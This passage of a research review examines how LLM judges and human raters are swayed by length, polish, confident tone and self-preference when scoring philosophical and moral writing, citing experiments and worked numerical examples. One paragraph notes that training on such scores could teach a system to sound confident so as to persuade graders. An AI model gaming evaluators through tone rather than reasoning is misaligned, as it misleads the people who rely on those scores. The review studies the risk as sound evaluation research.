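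The LLM judges favoured the reasoning model's story in 89% of comparisons, and the human readers did so in 58%. The reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models used for judging, which is evidence against a simple preference for familiar text. The judges gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between score and average sentence length. They also gave higher scores on four of the five aspects to stories with a less varied vocabulary.

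The gap between 89% and 58% could arise without bias. If GPT-5's stories were slightly better than GPT-4o's in every pair, a perfectly consistent judge would choose all of them, while readers who could barely tell the difference would split their votes. The readers did often disagree, with any two agreeing only 53.8% of the time. The results for the two DeepSeek models are harder to explain this way. Readers chose the reasoning model's story in only 42.9% of votes on overall preference, but the judges gave it the higher total score in 19 of 20 pairs. However, the readers' result is within the range that chance could produce.

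All five judge configurations favoured the reasoning models, and they agreed with each other far more than the readers did. If several LLM judges gave similar scores to essays on personal identity, their agreement could come from a shared bias towards short sentences just as easily as from reliable judgment.

Headings and lists, which are common in chatbot answers, also make writing look polished. The forum post *Don't let LLMs write for you* says that AI prose contains too many lists, each with a few items that serve no purpose. Lists help readers find the points, so they deserve some credit, but they also let the writer leave out how the points are related. An answer on lying to a dying patient might have the headings "Autonomy", "Trust" and "Consequences" without saying whether the damage to trust matters in its own right or only because of its consequences. A judge working from a checklist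 could credit all three headings, even though explaining that missing connection would be most of the philosophical work.

### A judge's preference for its own answers

A model that prefers its own answers when judging may do so because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They judged every pair in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first.

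Models that were better at solving the problems chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on mathematics problems and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes than weaker ones but were generally more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

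These two results are compatible because the model was usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 such comparisons the judge's answer is correct 960 times and the rival's 40 times. If the judge chooses its own answer in 950 of the 960 cases and in 34 of the 40, about 97% of its choices in its own favour are justified. Now suppose that the judge's answer is better only half the time, but that its rate of choosing its own answer in each kind of case stays the same. Only about 54% of those choices would be justified. The preference does little damage when the judge is nearly always right, but philosophers can't assume that level of accuracy.

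Chen and colleagues' results don't show that the models preferred their own wording, since a model that has made an arithmetical mistake may repeat it when checking and so reject the correct answer. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, this is judgment error, not judgment bias. This explanation fits the finding that judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before deciding. In philosophy, a model that confuses two senses of "possible" when it writes an argument may miss the same confusion when it grades one, and rewriting the answers in a common style would not help it notice.

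Perc (2025) claims more generally, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that language models only complete patterns of text and that plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. Chen and colleagues' evidence counts against a strong version of this claim. The models that solved more problems were also better at picking the correct answer, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, which would be surprising if they responded only to how plausible an answer sounded. Perc's concern is more credible for questions where nobody can check whether the judge has evaluated the argument or only its wording.

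### Expert authorship as evidence

If polish is a poor guide to the quality of an argument, readers might look at who wrote it instead. In 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued, in a post quoted by Daily Nous, that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. The reason is what Schwitzgebel calls evidence about evidence. A paper presents evidence for a view, and expert authorship is evidence that the view deserves attention. Schwitzgebel thinks expert authorship matters even if an AI system produces exactly the same text, because readers have limited time and often can't judge the details.

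Schwitzgebel's argument depends on the claim that experts think better than language models and that this affects their choice of words in ways they may not notice. On this view, an expert who reads and approves an AI draft does not provide the same evidence as one who writes the text, because a reader can easily accept a word that is roughly right, while a writer has to look for the right one. Schwitzgebel does not oppose every use of language models in philosophical writing.

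In the comments, Dale E. Miller accepts the point for a random unpublished paper but doubts that it applies to journal papers. He thinks publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that the author's identity hardly matters. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replies that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in some top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers have.

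Whether Grumpy Logician or Miller is right depends on how many bad papers reviewers accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of papers by experts and 5% of papers by AI systems are worth reading, and that reviewers accept half of the worthwhile papers. If they also accept 2% of the others, about 91% of the experts' published papers are worth reading, compared with 57% of the AI papers, and Grumpy Logician is right that authorship still matters. If they accept only 0.1% of the others, the figures are over 99% and 96%, and Miller is right. But if good prose gets 10% of the worthless AI papers past the reviewers, only about 21% of the published AI papers are worth reading. Miller's reply therefore holds only if reviewers are strict and polish doesn't fool them.

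Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's wording but objects to making human authorship a condition of publication. Nobody can verify human authorship, so editors would have to rely on pledges and their own suspicions, which would favour authors they already trust. Another commenter, Matt, questions the premise that human experts think better than language models. If that premise becomes false in some area of philosophy, the same argument would make AI authorship the better sign of good thinking there.

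Braham compares the situation with mathematics, where Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomial functions. Mathematicians began checking it, and Braham sees no reason for philosophers to behave differently. Patrick Lin replies that philosophical questions usually have no clear, verifiable answer, and that AI makes it easy to produce more arguments than anyone has time to answer. Braham points out that some philosophical claims can be checked, such as Kant's claim that his different formulations of the basic moral law are equivalent. Levy also suspects that context matters somewhat less for formal and deductive arguments than for others. Knowing who wrote an argument is probably most useful as evidence when the reader is least able to check the argument.

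Schwitzgebel's argument is mainly about what to read and how far to trust it. A rater in a blind comparison has already agreed to read both answers, and hiding the authors' names prevents the rater from giving Descartes 1.7 extra points for his name. It also removes a cue that might have helped the rater judge the parts they can't follow, so they rely more on the prose.

### Polish as a sign of thought

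Well-made prose used to be reasonable evidence of thought because it was hard to produce without thinking. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* argues that scholars who write their own paragraphs establish the logical connections between their ideas as they write. A student who can explain in a clear paragraph why Hume's doubt about "is" and "ought" doesn't apply to promises has probably understood something about both Hume's doubt and promises.

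Polish is evidence of good reasoning only if it is more common in well-reasoned work than in badly reasoned work. Suppose that half of all student essays are well reasoned, and that 60% of those are polished, compared with 20% of the rest. A polished essay then has a 75% chance of being well reasoned. If half of a language model's answers are also well reasoned, but 98% of those and 95% of the rest are polished, polish raises the chance from 50% to only about 51%. These numbers are also invented, but polish, like length, is clearly weaker evidence of good reasoning in a chatbot's essay than in a student's.

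Readers may also supply some of the missing thought. In *Show Us the Prompts*, Boudry (2026) points out that all writing leaves premises and steps unstated, and that readers fill the gaps by assuming the writer had something coherent in mind. Boudry complains that AI prose exploits this charity. Suppose an AI answers that a perfect copy of a person would be a different person "because identity requires continuity". A generous philosopher may think of a kind of continuity that the copy lacks, find the resulting argument quite good, and give the answer credit for it, even though the answer didn't specify the kind of continuity.

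Knowing that a text came from a language model can weaken this charity. A commenter called Meme on the Daily Nous post used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author would repay the effort, but has no such confidence in difficult passages from Claude. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a possibly similar change in 16 philosophy scholars studied over three years. As the scholars came to recognise that AI systems were formally competent, they drew a sharper boundary around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned that well-formed text is weak evidence of thought, or they may have raised the standard because a machine had met the old one.

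Readers often won't know where a text came from. Max Noichl, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detection software and its settings. As more philosophers use AI to tidy their sentences, readers will be able to infer less from polish about human authors as well. Deducting points for polish would be a mistake, since better prose doesn't make a good argument worse, and readers who correct for an irrelevant influence can overcorrect, as they did with the faint printing. A grader can instead write down the premises and conclusion in plain words before scoring, and check whether anything must be added to connect them.

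## How a confident tone affects judgment

Readers often take an assertive tone as a sign that a writer knows the subject. This is a reasonable guess, and it does little harm when readers soon find out whether the writer was right, but in philosophy they usually don't.

### Tone, probability and reasons

Suppose two drivers are equally careless. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home without incident. Here is one claim about them in two versions:

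- Hedged: "It seems the two drivers may be equally to blame, since only luck separates them. I'd put this at 70%."
- Unhedged: "The two drivers are clearly equally to blame, since only luck separates them. I'd put this at 70%."

Both versions state a probability of 70% and give the same reason, that only luck separates the drivers. They differ only in wording, since one uses "may" and the other "clearly". Confidence bias is the effect of that difference on a reader's judgment. Without changing the tone, a writer could also raise the probability to 90%, or strengthen the reason by adding that nobody can be more to blame for something outside their control.

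In real answers, tone is harder to separate from the claim. "Clearly" fits badly with 70%, and most answers state no probability, so readers infer one from the wording. Hedging also slightly weakens the claim, so even a rater who follows Cooper and colleagues' rule about tone has to decide whether a particular "may" is tone or part of the claim.

### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that people who sound surer know more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor gave moderate, reasonably accurate probabilities, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and the advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable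 they seemed to the students. The advisors expressed their confidence as probabilities, so the experiments didn't test the effect of words like "clearly".

Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy often works. Someone who says the train leaves at 6.10 has probably checked the timetable, unlike someone who thinks it's around six. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that when people know nothing else about a source, they rely on its confidence because they assume it shows how likely the source is to be right. Once they learn how well the source's confidence matches its accuracy, they use that instead.

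Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a test with two witnesses to a car accident. People first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made an error on a side issue, what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

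### Why the correction is weak in philosophy

To correct misplaced trust in a confident writer, a reader must learn that the writer was wrong, and philosophers seldom agree that someone was. Suppose a writer claims that two equally careless drivers deserve equal blame, even though only one of them killed a child. If a critic objects that nearly everyone blames that driver more, the writer can reply that nearly everyone is confused about luck. A rater who trusted the writer at the start still has no clear reason to stop.

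Philosophical claims are sometimes refuted. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. Raters can also catch a contradiction, an invalid inference or a misquotation, and one such error might make them distrust the rest of a confident answer. But they have less opportunity to catch errors when an answer makes few claims they can check. In a blind comparison, raters also don't know which earlier answers came from the same system, so a system's past errors don't give it a bad reputation.

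The effect of a confident tone on scores depends on how often raters find errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a confident tone adds one point to an answer's score, that a confident answer loses four more points than a cautious one when raters find an error, and that 40% of answers contain an error. If raters find 90% of the errors, as they might with an answer key, confidence lowers the average score by 0.44 points. If they find only 10%, as they might in philosophy, it raises the average by 0.84 points. The same system would then score higher by sounding cautious in science and confident in philosophy, and training on the philosophy scores could teach it to persuade graders.

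In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback affects whether people follow an advisor. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of them with an advisor, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the wrong model no less often than the accurate one (48% versus 38%).

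Even with feedback, the correction was incomplete. In one experiment with 123 students, the final question was one the student had been unsure about. On that question, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of the students who interacted with it, while Jones and colleagues would expect roughly 40% to switch by chance. The experiments didn't vary the model's tone, so they show how feedback affects trust in general, not how it affects the confidence heuristic. Jones and colleagues mention historical, interpersonal and political matters as ones that nobody ever decisively resolves, and the same is true of most philosophical questions.

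Writers have the same problem as readers. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback in life. Police officers, for example, become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience. A philosopher who has defended one theory of blame for thirty years may similarly have grown more confident without clear feedback.

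### Human raters and assertive answers

The clearest evidence that tone hides errors from human raters comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, or authoritatively and persuasively, or gave no direction about tone. (Other instructions varied how complex the language was.) Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, with permission to look facts up. Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, these were the shares marked as containing a factual error:

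| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims. The instructions changed content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the weight c. But it does show that raters can miss most of the mistakes in assertive text even when looking for them.

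A separate group of crowd workers scored overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may seem more assertive, rather than assertive answers seeming better. The question's wording is another reason for caution, because raters had to judge how "assertive and persuasive" each response was and would naturally call a good answer persuasive.

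In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer. People chose to rely on the system about 90% of the time when it began with something like "I'm certain it's", and to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it began with a hedge. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as much as on expressions of certainty. In the driver example, deleting "It seems" and "may" would probably make the claim sound confident, even without adding "clearly".

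Zhou and colleagues also examined four datasets of preference judgments that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters seem to have disliked hedging without particularly liking certainty. The difference in hedging is small and could be partly justified, because in Zhou and colleagues' tests of language models, answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53%. On factual questions, a hedge is some evidence that the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns this from factual text may apply it to philosophy, where a hedge could equally mean that the writer has noticed a good objection.

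The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. It scored the openings without answers attached, so these averages don't show how it would rank complete answers. Still, the pattern suggests that the single weight c in the score equation is too simple, because going from a hedge to a plain statement raises the score, but going further to "I'm certain" may lower it.

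Training data could also affect how sure models sound. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty (2025)* examined four datasets of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and found that expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of uncertainty in three of them. Zhou and colleagues found that models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before preference training, and less often afterwards. But the effect isn't uniform. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model trained on human preferences, how to make sloe gin, its ordinary answer was a warning that this might not be legal everywhere.

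### Longer explanations and trust

Length can affect trust in much the same way as tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a factual question correctly, based only on its explanation. For 179 of them, the explanations varied in both tone and length. Each began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some ended there (a median of 9 words), while others continued with a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

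People gave higher probabilities that an answer was correct when the model's wording was more confident. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would assign the higher probability to the correct one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing.

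The apparent effect of tone in this experiment may partly come from differences in the reasons given. In one physics example, two carts collide and stick together, but the long "not sure" explanation suggests that they might still move in different directions, so its readers saw a worse explanation as well as a less confident one. The length effect is more troubling for philosophy. If people can't use a hundred words of explanation to tell whether a factual answer is right, a rater who feels surer after reading a long defence of a theory of blame may not have learned anything about whether the defence succeeds.

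### LLM judges and hedging

LLM judges can penalise hedging even when they are given the correct answer. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" to answers to factual questions, and asked five judges whether each answer was correct according to a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Expressions of certainty lowered acceptance of correct answers by less than five percentage points with every judge. Human raters who used the same reference answers were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

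The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers. This appears to be a mistake in its main table, where that judge's results for correct and incorrect answers seem to have been swapped. Combining the separate results for the two source datasets shows that GPT-4-turbo also accepted GPT-4's correct answers less often when they were hedged, about 88.5% of the time compared with about 91.7%.

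Some of the penalty may not be bias. The hedges included "I don't know", "Seems unlikely" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a strict judge could fairly deny credit to an answer that begins by declining to give one. Still, the effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. A Llama-3-70B judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

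More recent reward models have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another (2026)* tested five of them on multiple-choice versions of school mathematics questions. A correct answer with added uncertainty scored higher than a plain incorrect answer only 25% to 47% of the time, depending on the reward model, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random.

The most relevant test on newer models is Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), *Style over Substance?*, because it concerns peer review, where the judge has no answer key and has to evaluate arguments as well as results. The text was scientific, however, not philosophical. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in a more confident and a less confident style, under instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six language models then reviewed each version separately.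 These are the results for three of them:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Less confident version scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% |

All six reviewers gave the confident version higher scores on average. For three of them the difference was modest, at 0.1 to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but it could change the decision for papers near the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the less confident one. Rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers made little difference to the scores, which suggests that tone can matter more than this kind of fluency.

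Again, the models mainly scored papers lower for hedging. All six models scored the less confident versions significantly below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. This is partly because the rewriting added far more hedges than it removed. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8, and the less confident versions 13.6. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, all three models they tested gave lower scores.

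Keeping the content fixed was also difficult. In a sample passage, the confident version describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content, while the less confident version has "while seeking to preserve". A method that seeks to preserve the content may fail, so some of the lower scores may reflect weaker claims.

### Calibration and unresolved questions

One remedy for misplaced confidence is to reward answers for being as sure as they should be. A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. Steyvers and colleagues measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar stated probabilities and calculating:

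calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average stated probability − share correct|

Suppose a system answers 100 factual questions. It gives 50 answers a probability of 90%, and 35 of those (70%) are correct. It gives the other 50 a probability of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The system is overconfident when it gives a probability of 90%, though no single answer could have shown this.

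For unresolved philosophical questions, nobody knows what share of a system's answers are correct. A system can give a probability of 70% to the claim that the drivers are equally to blame, and to 99 other disputed claims, but nobody can count how many of the hundred are true, even if each is definitely true or false. Reading a probability directly from the model's internal calculations, as Steyvers and colleagues did for factual questions, wouldn't help, because it would measure the model's confidence without showing whether that confidence is justified.

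A grader could use expert opinion in place of known answers and check whether philosophers accept 70% of the objections to which a system assigns a 70% chance of succeeding. But this measures how well the system predicts philosophers' judgments. If most philosophers share a mistake, a system that confidently repeats it will look well calibrated. Good calibration on factual questions is some evidence of sensible caution elsewhere, but a model could easily be well calibrated about capital cities and poorly calibrated about moral luck.

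Graders can still check whether probabilities are consistent. A system shouldn't give 70% to the claim that the drivers are equally to blame and 50% to its denial, since the two must add up to 100%. It also shouldn't give a higher probability to a theory of blame and a theory of free will both being true than to the theory of blame being true. These checks catch some confused answers, but a system that gives 99% to one view and 1% to its denial passes them as easily as one that gives 60% and 40%.

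### Do philosophers reward caution?

Trained philosophers might react to tone in the opposite way from crowd workers. They learn to look for counterexamples, and they can take a word like "clearly" as a sign that the writer is covering a gap in the argument. If they give extra credit for caution, c will be negative, and assertive AI answers will score lower than their reasoning deserves.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. Philosophers are presumably more reflective than average, and disputed philosophical questions are far from certain, so the finding could well apply to them. But the evidence is indirect, because the study concerns judgments of advisors rather than philosophical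 text, and being reflective in general is not the same as being trained to evaluate arguments. The finding also doesn't show that philosophers' scores would be free of bias.

A preference for caution would be just as easy to exploit. A developer could instruct a system to add "it is at least arguable that" to every claim, which would make its answers harder to refute without improving its reasons. An experiment could settle whether the bias favors confidence or caution by giving each philosopher a hedged, plain or emphatic version of the same argument. Every version would need to state the same probability for the conclusion, or a philosopher could reasonably treat the hedged one as making a weaker claim.

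## What human readers respond to in philosophical and moral text

Most of the experiments on length, polish and tone used general text, such as answers to everyday instructions. In a smaller group of studies, people read philosophical or moral writing by AI systems, usually alongside human writing and without knowing who wrote which. These studies mostly compared whole answers, so a higher score for the AI could come from better arguments, a more appealing presentation, or both. Studies in which researchers made the human and AI answers similar in length and style are more informative about the biases.

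### Imitations of Daniel Dennett

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether a language model could pass for Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind. They trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on his writings and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of which were the model's. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 425 people took part. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

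These figures measure how well people recognised the author, not how good they thought the answers were. Nobody in the experiment had to evaluate any reasoning, so *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, goes too far in treating such results as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning. The extra training gave the model Dennett's vocabulary and manner, but an answer can sound like Dennett without containing an argument he would have accepted. The experiment also gives no estimate of length bias, because a difference in length might have helped people guess the author but wouldn't show that they thought longer answers were better.

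Experts could compare an answer with what they knew of Dennett's views, but novices had little besides the prose to judge by, and it barely helped them.

### Moral advice from an AI and from an ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), laypeople rated the model's advice above that of a representative sample of people on measures such as trustworthiness and correctness, and also rated it above Appiah's.

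Meincke and colleagues see several weaknesses in this research. Some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so its training data could include Appiah's replies. Laypeople may overlook subtle flaws in moral reasoning. Differences in style could also explain some of the preference.

The same concerns about style and lay readers apply to *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing the source, then guessed which ones came from a computer. According to Meincke and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduate philosophy students on qualities including intelligence and trustworthiness, but could tell the two apart. Meincke and colleagues suggest participants may have been able to tell because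 nobody had instructed the model to write like a human expert. If so, participants were comparing two visibly different prose styles as well as two sets of reasons.

For their own comparison, Meincke and colleagues chose 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style and otherwise kept the instructions minimal. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both Appiah's and GPT-4's advice on a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

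On the rating scale, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48, so there was no clear difference. In the pairwise comparisons, readers chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6% of the time, academics and clergy 55.5%, and business students 51.3%. Only the online group's result is statistically distinguishable from an even split. Eleven experts made the pairwise comparisons, which is too few to show whether expertise reduces the preference.

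An example reply roughly guides the length and tone of a model's output but doesn't guarantee that either will match. Meincke and colleagues also note that an earlier study obtained similar results without giving the model an example, so imitating Appiah's style probably isn't what made the advice competitive. Readers can also prefer a reply because it is more useful to them, which isn't a bias. Someone who asks whether to report a dishonest colleague, for example, may find a tactful script for the conversation more useful than a careful argument about loyalty. Neither the ratings nor the choices show how much of GPT-4's score came from its reasoning.

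### Three years of blind ratings by philosophers

Trained philosophers might be less impressed by presentation. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 philosophy scholars, the same group whose changing views of AI Weinberg described. The group included both students and professors, and a few people dropped out before the study ended.

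Each year the scholars wrote questions that they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI. Eleven philosophy professors outside the group answered one question each, chosen at random, and a language model answered all of them. The scholars then scored the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using a rubric they had designed together. These were the average scores:

| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
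|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The same eleven professors took part every year, yet their average score rose by 0.46 points. Perhaps the later questions suited them better, or the scholars scored more generously. But more generous scoring across the board can't explain why the AI went from 0.60 points behind the professors to 0.44 points ahead. Fluency alone can't have decided the scores either, since GPT-3.5 already wrote smooth prose in 2023 and still finished well behind.

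The later models' answers may have been longer and more polished as well as better reasoned, and the procedure did not equalise length or style. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, so busy professors may not have written much. The averages are also uncertain because there were so few raters and human answers.

In 2025 the model led on every dimension, by 0.7 points for coherence, 0.5 for argumentative rigour, 0.4 each for accuracy, clarity and philosophical depth, and 0.2 for originality. This could be a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Smooth, well-organised text would gain most on coherence and less on the other dimensions. But a model that was exceptionally coherent and somewhat better at arguing would produce the same pattern.

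The originality scores are surprising because, in interviews, the scholars denied that AI could think originally. One complained that a model, when challenged on its argument about free will, merely repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory "to pad the word count". In a later version of the paper, which Weinberg quotes, the researchers call this mismatch a failure of expectation calibration, meaning that the scholars did not revise their beliefs as the model's performance improved. Weinberg suggests that stubbornness and shifting standards may partly explain the mismatch.

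The scores could also be misleading. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric may have missed what the scholars valued most, and that AI is good at imitating the form of deep thought. Padding is easier to notice in conversation, because a philosopher who has just raised an objection knows what a reply must address. The same digression might pass for breadth in a single written answer. Rescoring the answers after an editor had cut them to equal length would help show whether the scholars' interviews or their scores were the better guide.

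### Moral judgments with length and typing errors equalised

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, came closer to isolating surface features. Some of their 60 short scenarios posed choices with no moral issue, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer. Others were dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, impersonally, by diverting a runaway boxcar, or personally, by pushing someone off a bridge. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 judged whether each action was appropriate and gave a reason.

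Another 230 people each read about 45 of these answers. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and reported whether they agreed with its verdict and its reason. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older version of GPT-3.5, and 71% of the time with the newer version. They agreed more with the human answers on non-moral questions and more with the AI answers on personal dilemmas. Agreement did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas.

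Readers were more likely to think an answer was AI-written if it was longer or had no typing errors. But neither length nor typing errors had a detectable effect on whether readers agreed with the answer. Words such as "lives" and "save" tended to predict disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. This suggests that readers responded to the moral view in an answer, such as whether it treated a killing as justified by the number of people saved.

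Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers, add a few typing errors and imitate human examples. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from the human ones in length or number of errors. Readers correctly identified the source less than 60% of the time, which was still better than chance. The difference between how much readers agreed with human answers and with AI answers did not change significantly, but the p-value was 0.07, so a modest effect remains possible.

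This rewriting changed several features at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The comparisons with Dennett, The Ethicist and the eleven professors isolate even less, because they compare different answers by different authors. Oppenheimer's comparison of two translations of Descartes held the content of a philosophical passage roughly fixed, but it measured readers' opinion of the author. None of these experiments cleanly measures any of the three biases in philosophical text.

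Garcia and colleagues' data show no length effect, which is some evidence against a strong length bias in short moral judgments. This may not apply to essays, because agreeing that it's wrong to push someone off a bridge takes a moment and is different from scoring an argument. Readers who already have a view on the case also have less reason to be swayed by how much somebody writes about it.

### Marking down text believed to be from an AI

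Garcia and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction, with readers agreeing less with answers they believed an AI had written. This bias appeared in all three kinds of scenario and persisted after the rewriting. It doesn't show that the belief caused the disagreement, because readers were guessing who wrote each answer, and someone who found an answer wrongheaded may have assumed a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues similarly suggest that readers who agreed with an answer may have credited it to a human to avoid the discomfort of siding with an AI.

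Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, with 642 people, by randomly assigning who would learn the source. Before seeing any advice, participants chose a human adviser over an AI 72.6% of the time. Those who saw both pieces of advice with the sources labelled chose the human 53.2% of the time, and those who saw the same advice without labels did so 46.3% of the time.

Labelling therefore cut the AI's win rate from 53.7% to 46.8%. In the model of pairwise comparisons, this is equivalent to subtracting about 0.28 from D. Detailed answers had a 62% win rate among Hu and colleagues' human raters, which is equivalent to adding about 0.49. The texts and tasks are too different for a precise comparison, and some of the preference for detail was surely justified, but the penalty for a known AI source appears moderate.

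In the post that Daily Nous quoted, Schwitzgebel treats expert authorship as evidence. If he is right to do so, some of the penalty may be reasonable. But a label shouldn't change a score that is supposed to measure only the argument on the page.

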